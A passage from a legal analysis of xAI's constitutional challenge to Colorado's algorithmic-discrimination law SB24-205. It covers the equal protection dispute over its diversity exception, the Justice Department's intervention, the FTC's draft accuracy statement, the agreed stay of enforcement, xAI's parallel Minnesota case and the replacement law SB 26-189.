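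The patchwork argument still belongs in the *Pike* test, because a court should consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. xAI relies on *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), in which the Tenth Circuit compared the internet to railways and motorways and called for a "cohesive national scheme of regulation". Hartz narrowed that statement in *Quik Payday*. *Johnson* concerned sexual material on websites that anyone anywhere could open, so every state's law might have applied to the same page, whereas few states have any claim to regulate a loan to one person. Even for railways, the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on train length but left in place its earlier decisions allowing states to set crew sizes.

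Most decisions covered by SB24-205 were more like loans than like websites. xAI is further removed from those decisions than a lender is, because it supplies one model to customers in every state, so its argument for uniformity is stronger. But Count IV does not name any state whose law conflicts with Colorado's. A conflict would arise if, for example, one state required developers to equalize selection rates between groups and another prohibited it. Filling in fifty different disclosure forms would be expensive but possible, and a company would have to do so only if it did business in all fifty states.

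The last alternative xAI proposes is for Colorado to rely on its existing Anti-Discrimination Act. xAI describes that law as a ban on unfair practices in employment and housing, two of the eight fields that SB24-205 covered. The Act also does not require a software firm to tell a lender the results of its tests. Under *Pike*, an alternative counts against the state only if it would serve the local interest as well as the challenged law does, and a lawsuit after a refusal is a poor substitute for a warning before the model is used.

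## Does the diversity exception violate equal protection, and why did the Justice Department join?

In Count VI, xAI argues that SB24-205 violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by penalising some discrimination while exempting AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The US Justice Department joined the case on equal protection alone. xAI mainly challenges the diversity exception, but the department also challenges the duty to prevent unintended disparities, which was central to the act.

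### xAI's case against the exception

xAI relies most on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities said they needed diverse classes to train future leaders and expose students to different views. The Court applied strict scrutiny and found these goals too vague for a judge to measure. It also objected that the programmes had no "logical end point". Apart from preventing violence in prisons, the only purpose it listed as good enough for race-based government action was to remedy specific, identified discrimination that had broken the Constitution or a statute.

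*City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989) shows how specific the proof must be. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractors on its building projects to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had won only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years. The Supreme Court held that this comparison proved little because few residents of any race are qualified to run a construction firm. It also held that the city had not identified discrimination in its own building trade.

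Richmond's plan also covered Aleuts, an Alaskan people, although nobody had shown that the city's builders had ever mistreated one. The Court asked why Black contractors should have to share a remedy with an Aleut who moves to Richmond tomorrow. xAI asks the same question, substituting Boulder for Richmond. The comparison is partly fair, since Colorado's exception covered every protected characteristic in all eight fields and the General Assembly recorded no evidence for any of them, but Colorado did not impose a quota as Richmond did.

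xAI takes its test for evidence of past discrimination from *Concrete Works of Colorado v. Denver* (2003), a Tenth Circuit decision that binds the Colorado court. In citing it, xAI leaves out that Denver won. The city had set goals for the share of construction work that should go to firms owned by minorities and women, and the court upheld them because years of studies and hearings had documented discrimination in the local industry. So a government can pass the test, but only with a great deal of work, and Colorado had done nothing comparable for hiring, lending, health care and the rest.

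Some of xAI's other criticisms are weaker. It objects that the exception could benefit members of minority groups who have never suffered discrimination, while the act did nothing for the poor. It borrows a remark about Oprah Winfrey from *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency* (2024), in which a federal judge in Texas stopped an agency from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged and therefore eligible for its business services. SB24-205 made no such presumption and provided no services.

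xAI also treats all the protected characteristics alike, although strict scrutiny applies to only some of them, chiefly race and national origin. Courts judge distinctions by sex under an intermediate test, and distinctions by age, disability or veteran status under the lenient rational-basis test. An employer that used AI to find more veterans would hardly raise a constitutional question.

Colorado would almost certainly lose on the exception's racial uses if a judge applied strict scrutiny to them, but it is much less certain that strict scrutiny applies.

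### Did Colorado treat anyone differently by race?

The Equal Protection Clause binds states, not private companies. Richmond wrote its quota into its own contracts, and the University of North Carolina is a public body. Harvard is private, but it had accepted federal money on terms that forbid the same discrimination. Under SB24-205, a private employer or lender would have decided whether to use AI to diversify its applicant pool and whom to look for. Colorado did not require or pay anyone to do this, and it named no racial group that should benefit. It only chose not to penalise the practice under this act.

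A state can still be held responsible for private discrimination that it encourages. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a clause that California's voters had added to the state constitution to let owners refuse to sell or rent a home to anyone they chose. The Court reasoned that the clause went beyond repealing fair-housing laws and gave owners a constitutional right to discriminate. That precedent helps the Justice Department, which alleges that Colorado's act "authorizes discrimination", as Cooper and colleagues report.

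But Colorado gave nobody a right to discriminate. The act preserved all claims under other laws, including Title VII and an 1866 federal statute that forbids racial discrimination in contracts. The Supreme Court also held in *Crawford v. Board of Education* (1982) that a state that does more against discrimination than the Constitution requires may later do less. On that reasoning, an exception in an anti-discrimination law is not itself discrimination. xAI would answer that the legislature created this exception with race in mind, and that the Court in *Crawford* specifically said California had not classified anyone by race.

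Colorado's most harmless reading of the exception is that it covered only outreach that was already lawful. On that reading the exception did nothing, because only unlawful conduct counted as algorithmic discrimination anyway; to have any effect, it had to exempt something otherwise unlawful. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court distrusted a reading of Colorado's counselling law that made much of its wording superfluous, and xAI could raise the same objection here. The state could reply that legislators often add exclusions for reassurance, as the bill's sponsor probably did with the list of eighteen technologies, or that they wanted to cover doubtful cases, such as an employer that aims its job advertisements at one group.

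### Is xAI itself denied equal treatment?

xAI says the exception left it with an impermissible choice. It could keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and bear the full cost and risk of the act. Or it could make greater diversity, or the redress of past discrimination, the "sole purpose" of its AI and enjoy what it calls a safe harbor.

Here xAI leaves out the words about expanding a pool, which it quotes correctly two paragraphs earlier. Those words make the safe harbour much narrower. A developer could have used the safe harbour for a product that did nothing except find new applicants or customers. Grok also writes code and summarises documents, so it could not have had that sole purpose, and making it favour minorities would not have changed that. A customer that used Grok only for outreach might have qualified for that use, but the duty of care would still have applied to xAI's other high-risk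 business.

It is also unclear whom the exception treats unequally. The Equal Protection Clause protects "any person", and courts count companies as persons, but xAI does not allege that Colorado treated it worse than another developer because of anyone's race. Every developer could use the exception on the same terms. If the act distinguished only between products meant to widen a pool and other products, the rational-basis test would apply, and Colorado would easily pass it.

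xAI would do better to argue that the act made it discriminate against other people. In *Monterey Mechanical v. Wilson* (1997), a California law required bidders for state contracts to give a share of the work to firms owned by minorities and women, or to show that they had tried. The Ninth Circuit let a contractor challenge the law, because a government that requires someone to discriminate injures that person too. xAI could also try to assert the rights of the applicants and borrowers whom Grok would score, as the beer seller did for young men.

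These arguments don't work well against the exception, since nobody had to use it. They fit much better with the Justice Department's contention that the duty of care itself pushed companies to discriminate.

### What the Justice Department added

The United States filed its own complaint on 24 April 2026. Besides attacking the exception, the government argues that the act "compels discrimination" through liability for disparate impact. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it argues that the act made deployers monitor their systems' results, assess the risk of unlawful differences between groups and correct the systems, even if no court had found a violation. Because results "inevitably include disparities", deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

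xAI had touched on this in Count IV, where it warned that developers might overcorrect, but the Justice Department turned it into a principal claim. The change greatly raises the stakes. A judge who objected only to the exception could strike it out, as the Supreme Court did with the debt-collection exemption in *Barr*, and xAI would then have the same duty as before with one exemption fewer. If a state may not require companies to prevent unintended disparities at all, much of the duty of care falls, and the disparate-impact rules in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act become vulnerable too.

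The Trump administration already opposed those rules. In April 2025, the President ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, arguing that it pressures businesses to balance their staff by race. Four Supreme Court justices had raised a similar concern in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), warning that employers might adopt quotas to protect themselves from such claims.

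The government's best precedent is probably *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), under which a law can violate equal protection by pressuring people to prefer one race to another, even if it never orders them to. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, compared the racial makeup of each station's staff with that of the local workforce and looked more closely at stations that fell short. It set no quotas, but the federal appeals court in Washington held the rules unconstitutional because they pushed stations to hire by race.

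Colorado could answer that its act applied less pressure. It set no numerical benchmark and did not measure a company's customers or staff against the population. A company that took reasonable care met its duty even if a disparity remained. In using the word "inevitably", the government also overlooks that a deployer had to correct only unlawful disparities, even though disparities in general may be inevitable.

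That answer is less reassuring in practice, because a company may not know whether its disparity is lawful until a court decides, and equal numbers are the safest thing to show an investigator. Greater legal uncertainty makes it more tempting to equalise results. The pressure would have been greatest on deployers, who had to review their own results every year. xAI says it is not a deployer, and a developer might never see its customers' figures.

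### May a legislature forbid unintended disparities?

The Constitution does not forbid disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants did. The Supreme Court found no violation of equal protection because nobody had shown an intent to discriminate. Legislatures may prohibit disparate impact, as Congress did in Title VII, but *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer's effort to avoid it can be intentional racial discrimination.

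New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. That is a ratio of 0.59, well below the federal guideline of 0.8. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a mostly white group of firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which Title VII allows only if the employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

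The majority decided the case under Title VII and did not reach the constitutional question. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to face it. He doubted that the government could require private employers to discriminate by race if it may not do so itself.

New Haven did roughly what the Justice Department expects deployers to do. It saw a gap, feared a lawsuit and changed the outcome because of race. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may lawfully consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A developer does something similar when it tests a hiring model before release and drops a criterion that does not predict good work. An employer that rearranges a finished shortlist to improve its racial balance is closer to New Haven.

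Colorado's strongest authority is *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A civil rights group in Dallas argued that the state had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it set limits on them:

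- A statistical gap is not enough. The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it.
- The defendant may justify the policy by showing that it serves a valid interest.
- A court that finds a violation should concentrate on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that liability based on numbers alone might lead defendants to adopt quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The Justice Department shares this concern, but Kennedy cited it as a reason to limit disparate-impact law, not to abolish it. The decision interpreted a federal statute and did not decide an equal protection challenge, so it does not guarantee that Colorado would win. Kennedy and two of the four justices who joined him have since left the Court.

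SB24-205 did not spell out any of these limits. If "unlawful" is read narrowly, the law adopted the limits and defences of whichever other statute forbade the disparity. Where no other law forbids unintended disparities, companies would then have had to prevent only intentional discrimination. If the word is read more broadly, a company could have faced a claim over any disparity that disfavoured a protected group, and its only defence would have been to prove that it took reasonable care. The Justice Department's argument would be far stronger under this broader reading.

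Colorado's legislators later considered a bill, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, that would have removed the doubt by redefining algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of other applicable law. The bill did not pass. Colorado could cite it as a clarification of what the act had always meant, while the act's opponents could cite it as a sign that the act had meant more. A court would probably give a failed bill little weight either way.

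### Two uses of one hiring tool

Suppose a Denver engineering firm uses an AI tool to find applicants and score them out of 100. Last year 200 people applied, 20 of them Black, and the firm interviewed the 40 with the highest scores.

This year the firm asks the tool to suggest colleges and job sites where the firm has never advertised, and posts its usual advertisement there. Another 100 people apply, 30 of them Black, which raises the Black share of applicants from 10% to nearly 17%. The tool scores all 300 applicants the same way, and the firm again interviews the top 40. Some people who would have been interviewed in a smaller field lose their places to candidates with higher scores, but nobody's race has affected a score. In *Croson*, the Supreme Court recommended measures of this sort, such as simpler bidding procedures for small firms of every race.

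Now suppose the firm advertises as before but tells the tool to add five points to every Black applicant's score. A Black applicant with 78 points rises to 83 and overtakes a white applicant with 81, who loses an interview because of race. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust employment test results by race. A court would probably treat the tool's score as such a test, and SB24-205 could not have excused a violation of federal law. The exception also fits this use poorly, because the extra points change who gets an interview without bringing anyone new into the pool.

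The firm could also have the tool guess people's race from their names and addresses, then show the advertisement only to people it classifies as Black. This expands the pool, and the exception may have had a real effect in cases like this. But it also distributes job information by race. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington applied strict scrutiny to federal rules that pressed stations to recruit more minority applicants, because other people would be less likely to hear about the jobs. Colorado applied no such pressure, but the decision shows that outreach can still raise equal protection problems.

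| What the firm does | Does it treat individuals differently by race? | Does the exception fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the same advertisement in more places | No | Yes, if widening the pool is the sole purpose |
| Shows the advertisement only to one racial group | Yes, in who hears about the job | Probably |
| Drops a criterion that does not predict good work | No | No, but it hardly needs to |
| Adds points to one racial group's scores | Yes, in who gets an interview | Probably not |

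xAI's attack on the exception is strongest in the last row, where the exception probably did not apply. The third row matters most for the Justice Department's claim about compulsion. If companies can usually reduce unlawful disparities by changing a criterion for everyone, the duty of care does not force them to discriminate. If the only effective fix is to change scores by group, the government is right that the duty and the Constitution conflict. The tests of Grok and its rivals point both ways, because making a model ignore race can reduce its reactions to names but not the gaps that come from the résumés themselves.

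### How the government came to join

The administration had singled out Colorado's law months before xAI sued. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He complained that state laws increasingly made companies "embed ideological bias within models", and cited only Colorado's. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that no protected group suffers a "differential treatment or impact". The order's quotation from the act omits the word "unlawful", which comes just before "differential".

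An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump gave federal agencies several ways to pressure the states. He told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days and make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

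Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memo to staff on 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* noted that politicians in both parties had pushed back against the President's order. Cooper and colleagues point out that the Justice Department did not mention the task force when it announced the intervention, and that the Commerce Department had still not published its list by late April. But the intervention plainly served the order's purpose, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* also places it within the administration's wider campaign.

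The officials' explanations support that view. In a statement from the Justice Department (2026), Brett Shumate, the head of its Civil Division, condemned laws that "force AI models to produce false results", which repeats the order almost word for word. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". SB24-205 did not require a model to express any view about diversity, so the legal claim has to succeed on other grounds.

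In the order, Trump told the task force to look for laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. The Justice Department raised neither point against Colorado, possibly for a procedural reason. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States may join a federal case in which someone alleges a denial of equal protection on account of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Congress passed this provision when Black families were suing over segregated schools. Once xAI had alleged such a denial in Count VI, the Acting Attorney General could bring the government into the case by signing a certificate. To challenge the law on other grounds, the government would have needed the judge's permission to join or a lawsuit of its own.

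Chief Judge Domenico granted the motion the day the government filed it. He explained in a short docket order that the Civil Rights Act gave the United States an unconditional right to intervene, and that the motion was timely because it was filed fifteen days after the complaint. He did not have to consider whether the government's claim had merit.

Colorado did not oppose the motion. This doesn't necessarily mean it accepted any part of the claim, since the judge had to allow the government to intervene anyway, and the state agreed the same day to halt enforcement. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reports that Weiser's office declined to comment on the intervention.

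The Civil Rights Act also entitles the United States to the same relief as if it had brought the case itself. xAI wants an injunction that protects only xAI, but the federal government could seek a broader one, which would matter to the many developers and deployers that have not sued.

### The federal proposal of July 2026

Trump's order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The explanation was due in March. In July the commission voted 2–0 to publish a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for public comment.

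The FTC's theory rests on deception, not equal protection. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission assumes that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, to give users the best answer they can, so a company that secretly steers its answers towards some other goal deceives its customers. In the commission's view, wanting to comply with a state law is no excuse, and the federal ban on deception overrides any state law that requires it. Colorado is the commission's main example. In its announcement, the FTC said the state appears to be coercing companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives.

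The argument depends on secrecy, but SB24-205 required developers to disclose how they reduced the risk of discrimination. The commission could reply that such disclosure is not enough, since it would not accept a notice "buried in terms of service" that leaves customers with the wrong impression. But if a clearer notice would solve the problem, a company can obey both laws by providing one.

Weiser and about twenty other attorneys general objected on 31 July in a joint letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). The letter is the closest Colorado has come to stating its views on the substance of the dispute. The officials write that no model is neutral, because developers shape its answers at every stage, and that efforts to remove unlawful bias are "a feature, not a bug". They think customers expect a product to comply with the law. They also say that only Congress or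 a court, not a policy statement, can override state law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the commission to withdraw the draft.

Some of the attorneys general's examples do not answer the federal objection. One involves a tutoring company that used software to reject older applicants. Another involves a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded US citizens; it settled with the Justice Department in February 2026. Both are cases of disparate treatment, which the Trump administration does not defend.

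Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest is more useful to them. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the college each applicant had attended. A lender can remove that factor for everybody without looking at anyone's race, which is the kind of remedy the Supreme Court recommended in *Inclusive Communities*.

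The draft is also in tension with xAI's case. Arnold & Porter expect companies to object that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are too vague, and that designing a model is protected editorial judgement. xAI makes similar arguments against Colorado's law. If every choice in Grok's development were protected expression, the FTC would have trouble policing those choices too, though it could answer that it punishes misleading statements about a product, not its design. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that the draft leaves open how far the commission's theory of conflict with state law extends. None of xAI's six counts relies on that theory, so the company would have to amend its complaint to use it.

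## Why was the law halted without a ruling on an injunction?

xAI had not yet asked for an injunction when Attorney General Weiser agreed to pause enforcement of the law. On Friday 24 April 2026, fifteen days after suing, xAI joined Weiser and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case and temporarily halt enforcement. A magistrate judge approved the request the following Monday without considering whether xAI was likely to win.

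### What xAI asked for, and what it would have had to show

The headings of the counts in xAI's complaint refer to "Preliminary and Permanent Injunctive Relief", but the list of requests at the end includes only a permanent injunction, and only for xAI. This inconsistency matters little, because a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction has to file a separate motion, normally with sworn evidence. The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse contains no such motion. xAI also did not seek a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that usually lasts no more than two weeks.

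Irreparable harm was among the easier of the four things xAI would have had to show in a motion, especially on its speech claims. For the Commerce Clause claims, it could have cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Edmondson* (2010), in which the Tenth Circuit held that the cost of complying with an Oklahoma immigration law was irreparable because employers could not recover the money from the state. xAI alleges "enormous burdens" of this kind but would have needed evidence of them.

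The balance of hardship and the public interest also leaned towards xAI. A state normally suffers some harm when a court stops it from enforcing its laws, but Polis and Weiser had asked the legislature to postpone this one until January 2027. That request would have made it awkward for Weiser's lawyers to argue that Colorado could not wait.

The remaining part of the injunction test, likelihood of success, is the hardest. xAI needed only one strong claim, but an injunction based on that claim would have covered only the duties it challenged. The strongest was probably Count II, on disclosure, because Judge Martínez of the same court had blocked Colorado's social media notice requirement five months earlier. Count I would have required a judge to decide quickly whether a hiring score is speech.

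### Eighteen days on the docket

The court first assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Chung. Magistrate judges can preside over a whole civil case only if every party consents. Not every party did, so on 14 April the court randomly reassigned the case to Chief Judge Domenico, who referred scheduling and other preliminary matters back to Chung.

The act was to take effect on 30 June. Under the ordinary timetable, Weiser had until 12 June to answer the complaint, and Chung had set a first scheduling conference for 16 June. To get protection by 30 June, xAI needed either a quick motion or an agreement.

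On 24 April, the United States moved to intervene on equal protection grounds, and Domenico granted the motion. The same day, xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion to suspend the deadlines and stay enforcement, and the United States then filed a revised version on behalf of all three parties. On 27 April, Domenico referred the revised motion to Chung, who granted it that day and denied the first version as moot.

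Chung is a magistrate judge, and federal law does not allow magistrate judges to decide a contested motion for an injunction unless the parties have consented to their handling the entire case. He therefore could not have blocked the act over Colorado's objection. He treated the request as a question about pausing a lawsuit and, in one sentence, applied five factors from *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows*, a 2006 decision of the Colorado federal court: the plaintiff's interests, the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience, the interests of people outside the case and the public interest. None of these factors required him to consider whether the act was constitutional.

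### What the order forbids

*Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after that ruling.

The cut-off depends on when a violation happens, not on when the Attorney General acts. If the court rules on 1 June 2027, for example, he can never pursue a company for a violation on 10 June, but he can pursue it for a violation on 16 June. The order therefore protects companies more than a simple pause would, because a pause would only delay enforcement against the same conduct.

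The order also covers legislation "replacing or amending" SB24-205 that Colorado enacted "during this legislative session". SB 26-189 fits that description even though Polis signed it on 14 May, a day after the session's scheduled end, because legislators had passed it by then and the parties clearly wrote the clause with such a bill in mind. The clause would not cover a law passed in 2027.

The order barred Weiser from starting enforcement against anyone, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. xAI had asked the court to protect only itself, so even a complete victory would not have protected other developers or any deployers, as the order did. Because only the Attorney General could enforce SB24-205, the order left nobody able to enforce it.

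The halt has no fixed end date. If xAI never filed its motion for an injunction, the court would never rule on it, and the 14 days that follow a ruling would never begin. Colorado would then presumably ask the court to lift the stay.

No court has found SB24-205 unconstitutional or even probably unconstitutional. The headline of NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) suggests that a court overruled the state, but Weiser had asked for the order that binds him. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, correctly stresses that Weiser agreed voluntarily, but wrongly says that Domenico approved the deal on 24 April. Chung approved it on 27 April.

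### Why the parties agreed

The parties pointed out in their joint motion that the legislature might replace or amend the act before its session ended (quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit*, 2026). Weiser did not intend to write any rules until the session ended, or to enforce the act until he had finished the rules.

Under that plan, Weiser lost very little by agreeing to the stay. He would not have had final rules by 30 June, and the act might have changed by then. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 bill, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on a complex topic, and predicted a rewrite before 30 June. The agreement also meant Weiser's lawyers did not have to defend in detail a law he wanted changed, or risk a second defeat on compelled disclosures while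 their appeal against the first was pending.

xAI has not explained its reasons, but they are not hard to guess. It got the main practical benefit of a preliminary injunction without having to prove anything. Seven weeks earlier, Judge Bernal had refused it an injunction against California's training-data law. A second refusal would have been embarrassing, and a victory might have lasted only until the legislature replaced the act. What xAI gave up was the chance of an early ruling that it and other companies could have cited against similar laws elsewhere.

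The Justice Department claimed credit for the suspension. Shumate called it a "huge win for the American people" and wrote that Colorado had "immediately caved", according to NTD. There is some reason to doubt this, because xAI and Weiser filed the first joint motion without the government on the day it joined the case, so they had probably been negotiating already. Weiser may have known that the government would join the case and been more willing to settle as a result, but nothing in the docket shows this.

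Nobody in the case spoke for the people the act was meant to protect. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that the delay could expose Coloradans to "real and documented harms" from AI decisions about their lives. All three parties asked for the stay, so Chung heard no argument that it would harm anyone outside the case, and he found that it would not.

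### When does xAI have to file its motion?

Chung gave xAI 28 days to file its motion and, if necessary, an amended complaint. The 28 days begin after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205", to which Chung added "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. This could mean that the time starts when Colorado adopts rules under SB24-205 or under a law that replaces or amends it, or that the adoption of such a law is itself enough to start the time.

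Both Bloomberg Government and HR Dive (2026) reported the second version. If they were right, xAI had to file within 28 days of 14 May, when Polis signed SB 26-189, so the deadline was 11 June.

The docket suggests that xAI did not miss its main deadline. As of mid-November, it shows no motion, amended complaint or request for more time. Colorado had not complained that xAI was late, and the court had not asked for an explanation. The only entries after April concern a lawyer's withdrawal in October. This silence does not prove that the deadline was met or moved, since a court can overlook a missed deadline and an opponent can choose to ignore one. But it would be unusual for xAI to let its main deadline pass and for everyone else to say nothing for five months.

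The order's first paragraph supports the same conclusion. Chung used nearly the same phrase there, "SB24-205 (or any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205...)", which, read as a whole, plainly means whichever law is in force. This reading also fits the reason for the agreement. Weiser had promised not to enforce anything until he finished his rules, and a motion filed in June would have challenged a new law before anyone knew how he interpreted it.

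Writing the rules has taken most of the year. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) collected early comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the department had published a revised interim draft by then. Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. If the department adopted it on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file.

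Both sides would then need time to write briefs, and the judge would need time to decide, so the stay will probably cover at least the first weeks of the new law and perhaps several months. This matters to businesses outside the lawsuit because the stay binds the Attorney General. In a letter accompanying the interim draft, the department said that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind him.

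### How a similar request fared in Minnesota

Three months after the Colorado agreement, xAI sued another state but could not get a similar agreement. *xAI v. Ellison* concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that are not shown in the original photograph. The law prohibits website operators and software developers, among others, from letting users create such images, with penalties of up to $500,000. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much.

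The law was to take effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota refused on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing, which suggested that the harm was not immediate (Frank, 2026, *Order*). He had told the parties to discuss keeping things as they were until he could hear the motion on a normal schedule. They failed to agree, so he set a hearing for 19 August.

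On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that xAI would have acted more quickly if it had feared irreparable harm, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, since xAI did not dispute that the images did harm or that Minnesota had an interest in curbing them. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (MLex, 2026).

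xAI appealed the same day. Frank declined to suspend the law during the appeal, for much the same reasons, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. The company then took the request to the Eighth Circuit and won. On 2 October the appeals court halted the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had disputed that it sued late, and said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images.

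The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order therefore doesn't establish that the judges thought the law unconstitutional, because courts weigh other factors besides the chances of success when they grant an injunction during an appeal. A delay of under three months did not prevent the injunction. In February, the same court had counted a 16-month delay against Mary Franson, a state legislator seeking an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

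By that measure, xAI's timing in Colorado was both better and worse:

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Law enacted | 17 May 2024 | 7 May 2026 |
| xAI sued | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Time from enactment to lawsuit | Nearly 23 months | 81 days |
| Time left before the law was to take effect | 82 days | 5 days |
| Did the Attorney General agree to wait? | Yes | No |

When xAI files in Colorado, the state could point to those 23 months as a delay. xAI could reasonably answer that the legislature had postponed the act once and officials kept promising to rewrite it. Under *RoDa Drilling v. Siegal* (2009), the Tenth Circuit asks whether a delay was reasonable and whether it hurt the other side, so waiting for a promised rewrite might well be excusable. Colorado agreed to the delay since April, so it can hardly object to that period.

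A court may also assess the public interest differently than in the Minnesota case, where the state was defending a law that was already in force and aimed at a harm xAI did not deny. Colorado has accepted an order in which the court called a pause in enforcement "in the public interest", though the state could say it agreed only because a new law was on the way. Once that law and its rules are in place, the argument for further delay will be weaker.

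## What is left of the case now that the law has been replaced?

xAI wrote its complaint against duties that mostly disappear on 1 January 2027. SB 26-189 keeps the documents that developers give their customers and the notices that those customers give consumers. It contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exception. xAI can continue the case only to the extent that the new law harms it in much the same way as the old one did, and it would have to rewrite its complaint to explain how.

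### What the new law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law covers such a tool only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Consequential decisions fall in much the same fields as under the 2024 law, except that legal services are no longer included.

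The mortgage company and the software firm in the earlier example would both have less to do under the replacement law. The firm must tell the company what the model is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what categories of data it was trained on, and its known limitations and risks. It must also explain how to use and monitor the model, and give notice of material updates. These duties apply only if the firm marketed, configured or contracted the model for such decisions.

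The mortgage company must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the score.

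Under the draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law published in August, a lender could not explain a refusal merely by saying that it followed internal policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. If a risk score was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to disclose the score.

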